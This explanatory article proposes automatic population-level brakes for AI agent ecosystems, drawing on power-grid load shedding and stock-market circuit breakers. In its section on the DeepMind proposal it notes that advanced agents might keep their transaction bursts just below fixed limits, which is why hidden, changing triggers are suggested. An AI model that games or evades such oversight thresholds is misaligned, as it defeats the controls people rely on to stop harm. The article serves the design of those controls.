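# Automatic brakes for populations of AI agents, modelled on load shedding

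## What a population-level brake is

A population-level brake is an automatic rule that slows or stops many members of a system at once when an aggregate measure crosses a limit. It acts without identifying a faulty member. Power grids, stock exchanges and computer networks have such brakes, and some AI researchers now propose one for AI agents.

Load shedding on a power grid is the easiest example to follow. On the island of Newfoundland, a generating unit sometimes fails without warning. Demand then exceeds supply, and the frequency of the alternating current falls across the whole network. If it falls far enough, relays cut off whole districts, in blocks chosen beforehand, although the households there did not cause the failure. The relays measure only frequency. They don't need to identify which power station failed, because cutting demand moves the system back towards balance whatever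 the cause, and engineers can look for the fault afterwards. According to NL Hydro's *What is Under Frequency Load Shedding?*, this happens roughly five to eight times a year, to different blocks each time, and the outages rarely last more than 30 minutes.

The equivalent for AI would act on agents. An AI agent is a system, built on a language model, that plans a step towards a goal, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use this loop to distinguish agents from other AI systems in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government. By this definition, a coding assistant that edits a file, runs the tests and tries again is an agent, but a chatbot that answers one question and stops is not.

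An agent ecosystem consists of many agents, run by different owners, that act on the same services, markets or data. The agents can affect each other without exchanging messages, as when two strangers' shopping agents order from the same limited stock. When Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they had not yet seen one connect its agents across several business functions through explicit protocols. But agents inside a company can already interact through shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' own agents have started to appear as "users" of companies' customer services.

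### Brakes, kill switches and limits on one agent

A kill switch shuts down one identified system, usually on someone's order. It suits cases where someone already knows which system is misbehaving and can reach all of it. Reaching all of it can be hard because an agent may launch helper agents, which can keep working with nobody in charge after the owner shuts down the original. Lawmakers have taken an interest in kill switches, though Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, finds it unclear who would trigger one, what it would shut off and when.

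A spending or step limit also applies to one agent, but it works automatically, and nobody has to accuse the agent of doing anything wrong. The owner or the model provider (a company that runs an AI model and sells access to it) caps how much the agent may spend, how many actions it may take or how often it may call a tool. Such caps contain a runaway agent well but do little to limit the combined activity of many agents.

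Suppose a booking service can handle 50,000 requests a minute, and 10,000 agents are each capped at ten. Together they could send 100,000 without any agent exceeding its cap. To keep the total safe through individual caps alone, each cap would have to be lowered to five, the capacity divided by the number of agents. But no single owner knows how many agents there are, and the lower cap would still apply on a quiet night when only a few hundred are running. A brake on the total avoids both problems because it restricts agents only when their combined traffic nears 50,000.

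The usual term in this field, "circuit breaker", obscures these differences. It has been used for three mechanisms, and only one of them, pausing a whole market, is a population-level brake. Reid and colleagues use it both for these pauses and for rate limits on a single agent. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva use it for monitoring inside AI companies that calls for human intervention when an agent crosses a threshold.

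### The parts of a brake

A population-level brake has five parts. The signal is the aggregate quantity it monitors, such as grid frequency or an index price. The threshold is the value of the signal at which the brake trips, often combined with a delay so that a momentary dip does not trip it. The action is what the brake slows or stops, and how much of it. The restart is the conditions under which activity resumes, and the order in which it does. The authority is the body that sets the other four parts in advance and is accountable for the result.

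Grid operators publish most of this. Transpower's *Automatic under-frequency load shedding (AUFLS)* describes New Zealand's scheme, which disconnects about 32% of demand when a loss of supply pulls the frequency below 47.9 Hz, from its normal 50 Hz. According to the engineering note *Load Shedding By Frequency Relay*, load is disconnected in discrete steps, and a relay operates only after the frequency has stayed past its setting for a specified delay, which may be zero. In Western Australia, the operator begins restoring supply once the system is stable again, according to AEMO's *Under Frequency Load Shedding*.

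Designers of a brake for AI agents have to choose its threshold and the action it triggers together. A sensitive threshold catches trouble early but also produces more false trips, in which the brake triggers without any real danger. People will tolerate a fair number of these if the action is mild and the restart is quick. If the action is a complete halt and the restart takes a day, one false trip may be enough to make everybody demand a less sensitive threshold.

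Authority has had the least attention of the five. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper on interrupting AI systems, notes that the emerging literature on governing agents covers how the law should frame the relation between an agent and the person it acts for, but not how the law should design the stop itself, with "its authority, triggers, standing and review".

### Why act before finding the cause

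Sometimes no single agent is faulty. Reid and colleagues give the example of a market such as insurance or retail energy, with a few main sellers and many consumer agents that shop on behalf of their users. When one seller cuts its price slightly, the agents all notice at about the same time and switch to it. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, so the agents move together to whichever rival is now cheapest, and that rival raises its price in turn. Every agent did its job by finding its user a better deal. Removing any one of them would change almost nothing, and even an investigator with perfect logs would not find one to blame.

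Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions and responsibility can attach only to the participating agents as a set. Much AI safety work tries to align each agent's behaviour with its user's intentions and values. Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva similarly argue that agents that each meet this standard could still produce unwanted behaviour when they interact at scale. The insurance market example is hypothetical, but experiments on groups of language-model agents have produced similar failures.

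In a middle case, every agent has the same fault. This can happen because one owner can run many copies of an agent, and agents of different owners can share a model. Catching one faulty agent then helps little, because the others behave the same way.

In other cases one agent did cause the trouble, but nobody can identify it in time. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) measured how hard this is by comparing eight methods on 1,228 failed runs by teams of agents. Each method received the task and the record of the run, and had to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest-apart birthplaces of US presidents. A later agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the final answer repeated the mistake.

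Guo and colleagues' own method performed best, identifying the right agent 66.8% of the time and the right step 57.6% of the time, averaged over five sets of runs. In the largest set, it identified the right step in 78.8% of runs with four to seven agent steps, but in 56.1% of longer runs.

Conditions would be worse in an emergency than in these tests, where all the agents belonged to one team, a record of the run existed, and the question presupposed a decisive error. The obstacle in an agent ecosystem is getting a complete record, not the cost of computing, which was about $1.90 for the entire set of tests. Each organisation logs its own agents, and without shared infrastructure nobody can join those logs across organisations. On the open internet, many agents have no verifiable identity. Reid and colleagues cite Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, where security researchers could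 establish only around 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents.

Even with the full record, people may disagree about what caused a failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents a benchmark built on the premise that expert annotators can reasonably differ over which step was responsible, because they start from different assumptions about how the task should have gone. Such disagreement is tolerable in a review a month later, but it makes attribution a poor basis for deciding within minutes whose agent to shut down.

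A brake that acts without identifying the agents responsible harms owners whose agents did nothing wrong, just as load shedding harms the households in Newfoundland. When the cause is already known, a narrower remedy is better. For example, if an attacker has tampered with a tool that many companies' agents share, the operator of the registry that lists it can withdraw that tool and leave everyone else's work running. The case for a brake is strong only when damage grows faster than people can investigate it and a short stop would do much less harm than the damage. Nobody yet knows how often AI agents will create both conditions together.

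### The proposal for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a December 2025 Google DeepMind paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, gives the clearest short statement of the idea. They worry that general intelligence might first arise from many narrower agents pooling their skills, rather than in one powerful system. They want such agents to deal with each other inside a sandbox economy, a controlled market whose connections to the outside world all pass through monitored gates. Circuit breakers are one of ten design features they list for that market.

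The circuit-breaker proposal is one paragraph long. Automated monitoring would track indicators of systemic risk in real time. The suggested triggers include a rapid rise in the frequency of transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an abnormal share of resources, and the rate at which new tools appear in the network. The response would be tiered. At the most local tier, the market would automatically raise transaction costs or impose rate limits (caps on how many requests a service accepts in a given time) on particular fast-moving agents or sub-markets. The broadest tier would be "a full, system-wide pause on all non-essential agentic activity". A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full operation could resume once the anomaly had been classified and, if necessary, contained.

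Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to keep their bursts of transactions just below any fixed limit, so they want trigger conditions that change over time and stay hidden from participants. They treat stopping an individual agent as a separate power for authorised overseers, which is effectively a kill switch. The breaker's local tier also singles out agents, but it does so by their speed and without any finding of fault.

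The breaker is an untested design sketch. The paper reports no simulation of it and gives no threshold values. It also doesn't define "non-essential", the term in the scheme that people would dispute most during a halt. Tomašev and colleagues describe many of their measures as "yet to be fully developed in practice".

The restart rule looks like the weakest part. A grid operator can begin restoring supply once frequency is stable, even if nobody knows why the power station failed. Under the DeepMind rule, the agents wait until analysts have classified the event, so restarting still requires a milder form of attribution. Classifying an event as herding is easier than identifying who caused it, and may often be enough, but the sketch includes no time limit for cases the analysts cannot decide.

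The sandbox also matters because it would give its operator a view of the transactions and a registered identity, tied to a legal owner, for every agent. Agents on the open internet have no such operator. In August 2026, Reid and colleagues still listed halts across platforms as an open problem. They write that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure. No standards body has brought the operators together to build a joint mechanism, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for carrying out a halt.

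Current controls are narrower. Individual services have rate limits, and AI companies' monitoring typically covers their own models and agents. No known brake spans several model providers, but the Bank of England is considering a market-wide one for finance. *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), a speech the Bank's deputy governor gave in Sintra on 29 June, discusses how AI agents could affect financial stability. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* quotes her warning that agents which respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". Although the headline calls them "kill switches", the guardrails under consideration would limit or stop trading across a whole market, which makes them population-level brakes. For now, the Bank is experimenting with simulation methods, with the Bundesbank and the innovation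 hub of the Bank for International Settlements, to learn which aspects of an agent's design could drive herding.

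## How power grids shed load automatically

Under-frequency load shedding, the kind of scheme used in Newfoundland, can rely on frequency alone because large generators on a connected grid turn in step, which keeps the frequency nearly the same everywhere. A relay in any substation can therefore detect a shortage anywhere on the grid from the frequency of its local supply, without a link to a control room.

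Voltage would be a much worse signal than frequency because it depends mainly on conditions nearby. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) reports that during the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, voltage disturbances stayed largely within the Iberian Peninsula, while frequency disturbances spread across the whole continental European grid.

AI agents share no physical quantity of this kind, so whoever builds a brake for them will have to construct the signal, probably from counts that different companies hold.

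### How fast the frequency falls

When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the missing energy comes out of the generators' spinning rotors, which slow down. The frequency initially falls, in hertz per second, at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2H)

Here f₀ is the normal frequency, 50 Hz in Europe and Australia and 60 Hz in North America. ΔP is the power shortfall as a fraction of load. H, the inertia constant, is the kinetic energy stored in the rotating machines divided by their rated power, in seconds. A grid with H = 4 seconds stores as much energy in its rotors as its generators deliver in four seconds at full power. The 2 appears because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so slowing a rotor by 1% releases about 2% of its energy. This simple form of the formula treats the load and the generators' rated power as equal.

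Suppose a 50 Hz grid with H = 4 seconds suddenly lacks 10% of the power its customers are drawing. The frequency falls at 50 × 0.10 / (2 × 4) = 0.625 Hz per second. It reaches 49 Hz, where European grids begin to disconnect customers, after 1.6 seconds. An engineer could not read the alarm, choose which districts to cut and disconnect them in that time.

The formula gives only the initial rate. Motors draw less power as they slow down, and power stations with spare capacity raise their output, so the grid often recovers from small losses before any relay trips.

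When inertia is low, a grid has less time to respond to a loss of generation. Solar panels and most modern wind turbines connect through power electronics, which do not add inertia the way a heavy rotor does. *Rethinking the green power grid* estimates that H was 2.19 to 2.69 seconds for the Iberian system at the time of the blackout. At those values, the 10% shortfall in the example would lower the frequency by 0.9 to 1.1 Hz per second, so it would reach 49 Hz in about one second.

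### The settings of a scheme

Designers of a shedding scheme choose the frequencies at which relays trip (the set points), the amount of load in each block, the time delays and the total load that the scheme can drop.

In North America, the standard for these choices is PRC-006, from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). Version 5 of the standard, *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding*, took effect in April 2021. It lets regional planners choose most of the settings, but the settings must pass a simulated test. Planners first identify the parts of the grid that might break away and have to run alone as "islands". They then simulate shortfalls of up to 25% in each island, calculated as load minus generation, divided by load. The simulated frequency must stay above a floor that starts at 58.0 Hz and rises after two seconds, and below a ceiling that starts at 61.8 Hz.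 The test ends after 60 seconds, or earlier if the frequency settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

The floor is there to keep generators running. Many generators disconnect automatically at low frequency to prevent damage, and if they do so before enough load disconnects, the shortage gets worse. Planners must therefore include in the simulation any sizeable generator that would trip early. They repeat the assessment at least every five years.

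SERC, the reliability body for much of the southeastern United States, adds specific numbers in its *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding Requirements*. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, recommended settings for continental Europe in its *Technical background for the Low Frequency Demand Disconnection requirements* (2014), a simulation study meant to support binding rules.

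| Setting | SERC | ENTSO-E, 2014 recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal frequency | 60 Hz | 50 Hz |
| First set point | between 59.3 and 59.6 Hz | 49.0 Hz |
| Last set point | 58.2 Hz or higher | 48.0 Hz |
| Number of steps | at least 3 | 6 to 10 |
| Gap between set points | 0.2 to 0.5 Hz | 0.1 to 0.2 Hz |
| Total load in the scheme | at least 30% of peak demand | 40–50% of yearly average load |
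| Timing | relay delay of at least 0.1 seconds | 0.15 seconds or less from detection to disconnection, and never more than 0.3 |

European grids shed load automatically as the frequency falls from 49 to 48 Hz. Before that, from 50 down to 49 Hz, reserve power can correct the shortage before any household loses supply. Generating units must be able to keep running down to 47.5 Hz, so an operator can use the half hertz below 48 Hz for a last emergency measure of its own.

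A scheme with three blocks of 10%, set at 59.5, 59.1 and 58.7 Hz, would fit SERC's limits. Suppose H is 4 seconds, supply suddenly falls 18% short of demand, and relays and breakers together take 0.2 seconds to disconnect a block. The frequency falls at 1.35 Hz per second and passes 59.5 Hz after about 0.4 seconds. The first block disconnects at roughly 59.2 Hz, which reduces the shortfall to 8% and slows the fall to 0.6 Hz per second. The frequency then passes 59.1 Hz, and the second block disconnects just below 59.0 Hz. Supply now exceeds demand by 2%, so the frequency starts to rise and the third block stays connected. The whole sequence takes about one second and requires no communication between relays.

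### Why operators shed load in stages

A relay measures the grid's frequency, which does not directly indicate how much power is missing. The scheme therefore drops load in blocks, and if the frequency is still falling after one block, it drops the next. If it dropped every block at once, it would shed enough load for the worst case every time, even after the loss of a single power station.

ENTSO-E's study shows how sensitive the result is to block size. ENTSO-E simulated 15 possible schemes, and the mix of national settings then in use, against sudden losses of 1% to 60% of load. A result counted as good if the frequency ended within 0.1 Hz of normal and stayed below 50.2 Hz throughout.

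Four blocks of 12.5% failed at peak load whatever the size of the loss, because each block was so large that the frequency overshot. With ten blocks of 2%, the frequency did not recover to 50 Hz even after all ten had been shed. Eight blocks of 5% gave good results for every loss when the model contained no small-scale wind or solar generation, but most results became borderline when it was included. Schemes whose blocks grew or shrank from step to step did worse than those with equal blocks. Together, the national settings of the time dropped about 13% of load at 49.0 Hz, which was too much for the smaller and more likely losses.

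Dropping too much load creates a surplus of generation, which pushes the frequency and often the voltage above normal. Protective settings then disconnect some generators, including many older solar installations, and the shortage returns. Dropping too little leaves the frequency low or lets it keep falling until generators disconnect. For example, on 4 November 2006 the European grid split, leaving its western part about 8.9 GW short of its total load of 190 GW. According to ENTSO-E, low frequency then tripped another 10.9 GW of generation, more than the original shortfall. The grid survived, but its shedding scheme had to make up for both losses.

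Delay can also cause excessive shedding. At 0.625 Hz per second, the frequency falls by almost 0.2 Hz in 0.3 seconds, the maximum delay ENTSO-E allows. If the set points are only 0.1 Hz apart, the next block's relays will start to trip before the first block has disconnected, even if the first block alone would have been enough.

Some relays respond to the rate at which frequency falls, which lets them act before it gets low. ENTSO-E recommends restricting these relays to areas that regularly import much of their power, because a nearby short circuit can disturb the measurement and cause a false trip. NERC generally requires the frequency to settle at 59.3 Hz or above, but in Québec the limit is 59.0 Hz. According to the explanation in NERC's standard, setting Québec's relays to meet the higher limit would have cut off customers frequently without making the system more reliable.

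### Great Britain, 2019, and South Australia, 2016

Great Britain's scheme worked as intended on 9 August 2019. National Grid ESO, then the system operator, reported that lightning struck a transmission line north of London shortly before 5 pm. At almost the same time, the Hornsea offshore wind farm lost 737 MW of output and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas power station lost 244 MW. Around 500 MW of small generators on local networks also disconnected because their protection systems reacted to the disturbance.

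The operator held about 1,000 MW in reserve, enough for the largest single loss it had planned for. The reserve stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz, but then a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped. The frequency dropped to 48.8 Hz, the first set point of the British scheme, and relays cut off about 1.1 million customers. The frequency returned to normal within about five minutes without the later stages of the scheme acting, and everyone had power again within the hour.

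On 28 September 2016, the frequency in South Australia fell too quickly for load shedding to work. Storms damaged transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips. Protection settings in nine wind farms responded to the repeated dips by reducing output, and the state lost 456 MW of generation in less than seven seconds. Its main link to neighbouring Victoria made up the difference, became overloaded and disconnected. According to *Power system security*, a fact sheet from Australia's energy rule-maker, the AEMC, the link disconnected at 15:48 local time and every customer in South Australia lost supply.

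After the link disconnected, the frequency fell at around 6 Hz per second, almost ten times the rate in the worked example. At that rate, it drops from 49 to 48 Hz in a sixth of a second, about the time ENTSO-E recommends for a relay and breaker to disconnect one block. The remaining power stations shut down before the scheme could rebalance the system.

The same link had failed unexpectedly before without blacking out South Australia. In its final report, *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017), the Australian market operator AEMO identified much lower inertia as the key difference. Fewer conventional generators were running, so the frequency fell faster than the shedding scheme could handle. AEMO concluded that a total blackout was inevitable once the state had separated from the rest of the grid.

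Seven months earlier, in February 2016, AEMO and ElectraNet's *Renewable Energy Integration in South Australia* (2016) had warned that closures of conventional plants and growth in wind and rooftop solar were making the state more prone to rapid changes in frequency. The scheme's set points and blocks had suited the old grid, but the grid had changed and the scheme was now too slow. The rule changes that followed therefore went beyond relay settings. AEMC lists new rules on inertia, system strength and emergency frequency control.

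### Spain and Portugal, 2025

On 28 April 2025, load shedding operated in Spain and Portugal, but both countries still lost all supply. The underlying problem was excessive voltage, which frequency relays do not measure. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* describes the event as the most severe blackout in Europe for more than 20 years and the first of its kind.

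High voltage on a grid is closely connected with reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that supplies it raises the voltage. Long transmission lines supply reactive power when they carry little load. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed it, but only in proportion to the power they were generating, so the voltage rose if a plant reduced its output or disconnected.

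Shortly after noon, power and voltage on the grid began to oscillate. Operators damped the oscillations by connecting more lines and reducing exports to France, standard steps that tend to raise voltage. Between 12:32:00 and 12:32:48, the output of large renewable plants also fell by about 500 MW. Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that this drop alone changed the reactive power balance by about 100 Mvar.

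At 12:32:57, a transformer in the province of Granada disconnected. It had been delivering 355 MW to the grid and absorbing 165 Mvar of reactive power. The voltage there then rose from just under 418 kV to 424 kV, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), a report by the Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica. Plants in Badajoz disconnected next, 19 seconds later, and a further group in five provinces followed about a second after that. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) puts these two losses at 727 MW and 928 MW. Each disconnection meant that less reactive power was absorbed, which raised the voltage at other plants and caused their overvoltage protection to disconnect them too.

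The frequency began to fall visibly only at about 12:33:19. Red Eléctrica gives the order in which the defences acted:

- At 49.5 Hz, relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps that were filling hydroelectric reservoirs.
- At 49.3 Hz, another 588 MW of pumps went.
- From 49.0 Hz, relays disconnected customers, including 1,402 MW of large industrial sites as well as districts on the local networks.
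- At 48.46 Hz, the alternating-current lines to France opened, which kept the collapse from spreading north.

The pumps and industrial sites alone accounted for almost 4,000 MW, about twice what the three main disconnections had removed. This was not enough because generators kept tripping. A direct-current link, set to carry constant power, also kept exporting 1,000 MW to France while Spain was short of power. In the 1.1 seconds after the French lines opened, the frequency fell to 47.79 Hz, at about 0.6 Hz per second, and a nuclear unit tripped. The Spanish system collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the transformer in Granada disconnected.

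Shedding also made the voltage problem worse. Disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage. Red Eléctrica writes that this spread the problem from the south, where most of the plants had tripped, to the northern half of the country. Albustami and Taha, who draw on ENTSO-E's full report, are more cautious, noting that overvoltages were widespread before the shedding as well as during it. The evidence does not show that Spain would have kept its power if the relays had not disconnected customers. Red Eléctrica believes the system had by then lost too much generation to be saved.

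Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, and ENTSO-E's European investigation panel emphasise different problems. Red Eléctrica stresses that conventional power stations did not control voltage as required, and that several plants disconnected although the voltage at their grid connection was within limits. The panel lists those problems too, but adds others closer to the operator's own role. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, had to be switched by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed voltages of up to 435 kV on its main network, compared with 420 kV in Portugal, which left little margin before plants disconnected.

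Red Eléctrica (2025) says that low inertia, the main problem in South Australia, did not cause this blackout. The operator has an interest in that conclusion, but ENTSO-E's panel also left low inertia out of its published diagram of root causes. More inertia would have slowed the fall in frequency, but generators would still have disconnected because of the voltage.

Engineers already knew that shedding raises voltage. NERC's standard provides for automatic switching of equipment to control overvoltage after load shedding, where a scheme requires it, and its test limits how high the voltage may go relative to frequency. ENTSO-E's 2014 simulations used a single average frequency for the whole continent and left out the effect of voltage on load. ENTSO-E acknowledged that local problems such as voltage instability could produce unexpected results, and that shedding would sometimes fail to prevent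 a blackout. A scheme can thus pass every test of its effect on frequency and still fail because of a quantity the tests leave out. Designers of a brake for AI agents could make the same mistake if they simulated only the signal that trips it.

ENTSO-E's panel now recommends modernising defence plans to cover fast changes in voltage. The response would have to be automatic. Albustami and Taha report that the panel found manual control too slow for the last 38 seconds, when only equipment that adjusts voltage continuously could have limited the rise. They propose software that would warn operators earlier by calculating which plants would disconnect after a given event. On a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points, the software detected the event that started an Iberian-style cascade.

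### When a district produces its own power

Rooftop solar can make older shedding schemes less effective or even harmful, because they assume that every district draws power from the grid. Suppose the homes and businesses in a district use 20 MW at midday while their panels produce 15 MW. Disconnecting the district relieves the grid of only 5 MW, because the panels normally shut down too. If the panels produce 26 MW, the district is sending 6 MW to its neighbours, and disconnecting it makes the shortage 6 MW worse.

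The relay still trips at the right frequency, and the scheme's documents may still list the district as a 20 MW block. The error is also largest at sunny midday hours, when solar power tends to displace conventional generators and inertia is low. Operators can struggle to detect the error because they often have no direct measurements from small installations. In the minutes before the Iberian blackout, Red Eléctrica noticed an unexplained demand rise of about 845 MW. It later attributed nearly 700 MW of this to lost output from installations below 1 MW, which it could not observe.

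One remedy is to choose the districts more carefully. In a 2014 study, ENTSO-E advised operators not to count areas with a lot of local generation as load available for shedding. It also expected them to install more relays and to move relays from the boundary of the transmission network to lower-voltage lines. Relays there can cut only the streets that are consuming power, whereas a relay at a large substation cuts everything behind it, including streets full of solar panels.

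The relay can also check which way power is flowing. With reverse power blocking, it does not disconnect a line that is sending power back to the grid, because doing so would worsen the shortage. But the load on that line also stays connected, so on a sunny day the relays may be unable to drop as much load as planned. Albustami and Taha mention that ENTSO-E's full report on the Iberian blackout discusses reverse power blocking and the poor visibility of small generators.

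Better studies can reveal the gap beforehand. Whitaker (2022), of the engineering consultancy TRC, summarises a NERC guideline that advises planners to simulate local generation, including the voltages and frequencies at which it disconnects. It also recommends testing schemes under conditions other than peak demand. A scheme that can drop 30% of load on a winter evening may have far less to drop at noon in spring.

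In Western Australia, the operator, AEMO, has been reviewing the problem with the network company Western Power. Early results suggested that the existing requirements were adequate but would need refining as local generation grew. If too little load is available for shedding on the day, AEMO can order additional generators to run, which adds reserves and inertia. It can also limit the output of large generators, so that the sudden loss of one would leave a smaller gap. Both steps make load shedding less likely to be needed, although neither increases the load available to shed.

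## How stock exchanges halt trading

Stock exchanges halt all trading once prices have fallen by a set amount, regardless of who is selling or why. These halts resemble load shedding, except that traders who know the threshold may hurry to sell before a halt locks them in, whereas expecting a power cut does not lead households to use more electricity.

The US halts were a response to the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. Some of the selling came from the many pension funds and other large investors that followed a rule called portfolio insurance. To limit their losses, they sold shares as prices fell and bought them back as prices rose.

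In a simple version, the fund chooses a floor for its total value and holds shares worth three times the gap between its current value and the floor. A $100 million fund with a floor of $80 million therefore holds $60 million in shares and the rest in cash. If share prices fall by 10%, the fund loses $6 million and the gap shrinks to $14 million. Three times that gap is $42 million, but the fund still holds $54 million in shares, so it sells $12 million.

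This is prudent for one fund, but in 1987 many funds followed similar rules, so a fall in prices led to sales, which lowered prices further and required more sales. Most funds sold stock index futures, contracts whose value follows an index, because these were cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate shares. Other traders then bought the futures at the lower prices and sold the shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

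In January 1988, the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms, chaired by Nicholas Brady, reported on the crash. It calculated that portfolio insurers had sold futures equivalent to about $4 billion of shares on 19 October. Trading had also broken down in places without anyone ordering a halt, as orders went unfilled and some dealers stopped answering their phones. The Task Force preferred halts designed in advance to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure", as quoted in the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). It wanted these halts to cover shares, options and futures together, because selling in one market spread to the others.

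### The present US rules

Exchanges decide whether to call a market-wide halt by comparing the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, with its closing value on the previous day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) and the US regulator's investor guide, *Stock market circuit breakers*, give the same three thresholds.

| Fall since the previous close | Before 3:25 pm | From 3:25 pm |
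|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | trading continues |
| 20% | market closes for the day | market closes for the day |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day. If prices recover after the 7% halt and then fall past 7% again, trading continues unless the fall reaches 13%.

These thresholds took more than 20 years to settle. The first version, in 1988, set them in Dow points instead of percentages. A fall of 250 points stopped trading for an hour, and a fall of 400 points stopped it for two. Those falls equalled 12% and 19% at the time, but share prices rose so much that by July 1996 the same falls equalled only 4.5% and 7%. The exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but not by enough.

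The brake first tripped at 2:36 pm on 27 October 1997, when the Dow was down 4.54%. The market had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Trading resumed half an hour later, and the Dow dropped another 200 points, reaching the second threshold at 3:30 pm and closing the market for the day. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, found little sign of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt, which makes it a false trip in the terms used for AI agents. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, many in the industry also believed that the second threshold had added to the selling, because it was so close to the first and reaching it would close the market.

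The exchanges switched to percentages in 1998, with thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%, and lowered them to the present levels after a crash in 2010. The SEC made the rules permanent in March 2022. A limit on AI agents set as a fixed number of transactions would go out of date as the Dow thresholds did, and sooner if the number of agents grows quickly.

A separate mechanism, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets price bands for individual securities. Exchanges may not execute trades outside a security's band, which is centred on its average price over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% either side of that average for most large companies' shares and 10% for most smaller companies' shares. Low-priced shares have wider bands, and some bands widen near the close. If a large company's share has averaged $100, for example, it can trade between $95 and $105. If sellers' best offers drop to $95 and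 buyers don't take all of them within 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes. The same applies when buyers' best bids reach $105.

The bands respond to how fast a share's price moves, while the market-wide thresholds respond to how far the S&P 500 has fallen. A share that lost 1% every five minutes could lose more than half its value in a day without touching its band. A single mistaken order can push one share through its band in a second while the S&P 500 hardly moves.

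### The Flash Crash and 24 August 2015

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 pm and rebounded within minutes. The first threshold for a market-wide halt was then 10%, so trading continued. Even a 10% fall would not have stopped it, because the rules did not allow a halt at that threshold after 2:30 pm.

A much smaller brake did act at about 2:45 pm, when the Chicago futures exchange CME automatically paused its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds after a rapid 5% fall. The joint inquiry by the SEC and the futures regulator found that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause. Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. Five seconds is a long time for trading programs that react to each other in milliseconds, though it is too short for people to reconsider anything.

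The pause covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover, and some traded for one cent because the only bids left were placeholders that nobody had expected to be used. The regulators responded with the lower market-wide thresholds and with pauses for single shares, which the price bands later replaced.

The bands were severely tested on the morning of 24 August 2015, when US shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China. SEC staff later counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day. Most were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares and trade like a share. The S&P 500 never fell more than about 5.3%, so there was no market-wide halt, but one of the largest funds tracking the index briefly lost about a quarter of its value.

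The price of a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because professional traders profit from any gap. If the fund is cheaper than its shares, they buy the fund and sell the shares. That morning many of the shares had opened late or were paused, so the traders couldn't work out what they were worth or sell them to cover their risk. Many traders withdrew or offered very low prices. The funds then fell through their own bands and paused too. After trading resumed, the bands also slowed the recovery, since a fund that had dropped far too low could hit its upper limit several times on the way back.

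Each pause followed its rule, but together the pauses broke a link that kept prices sensible elsewhere. Separate brakes on services that AI agents use could have a similar effect. If one service stops supplying data while another continues to take orders, agents may keep acting on stale or missing information. When the US exchanges later reviewed their rules, they considered whether many single pauses should trigger a market-wide halt, but did not add such a trigger.

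### China's four days with a market-wide halt

China introduced a market-wide halt at the start of 2016, on top of an existing rule that limited most shares to a 10% move each day. If the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. If it moved by 7%, the market closed for the day.

The index hit both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day under the new rule. After trading resumed from the first halt, the index fell the remaining two percentage points in less than ten minutes. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, including the 15-minute pause. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

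The narrow gap between the thresholds was probably a large part of the problem. In the first pause, every investor could see that a further fall of two percentage points would make it impossible to sell until the next day, so the obvious response was to sell as soon as trading resumed. The US rule leaves six points between the first and second thresholds, and the second causes only another short pause.

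*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, a study of the two days, found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices to new information, and contributed to larger and faster price swings. But investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire.

### March 2020

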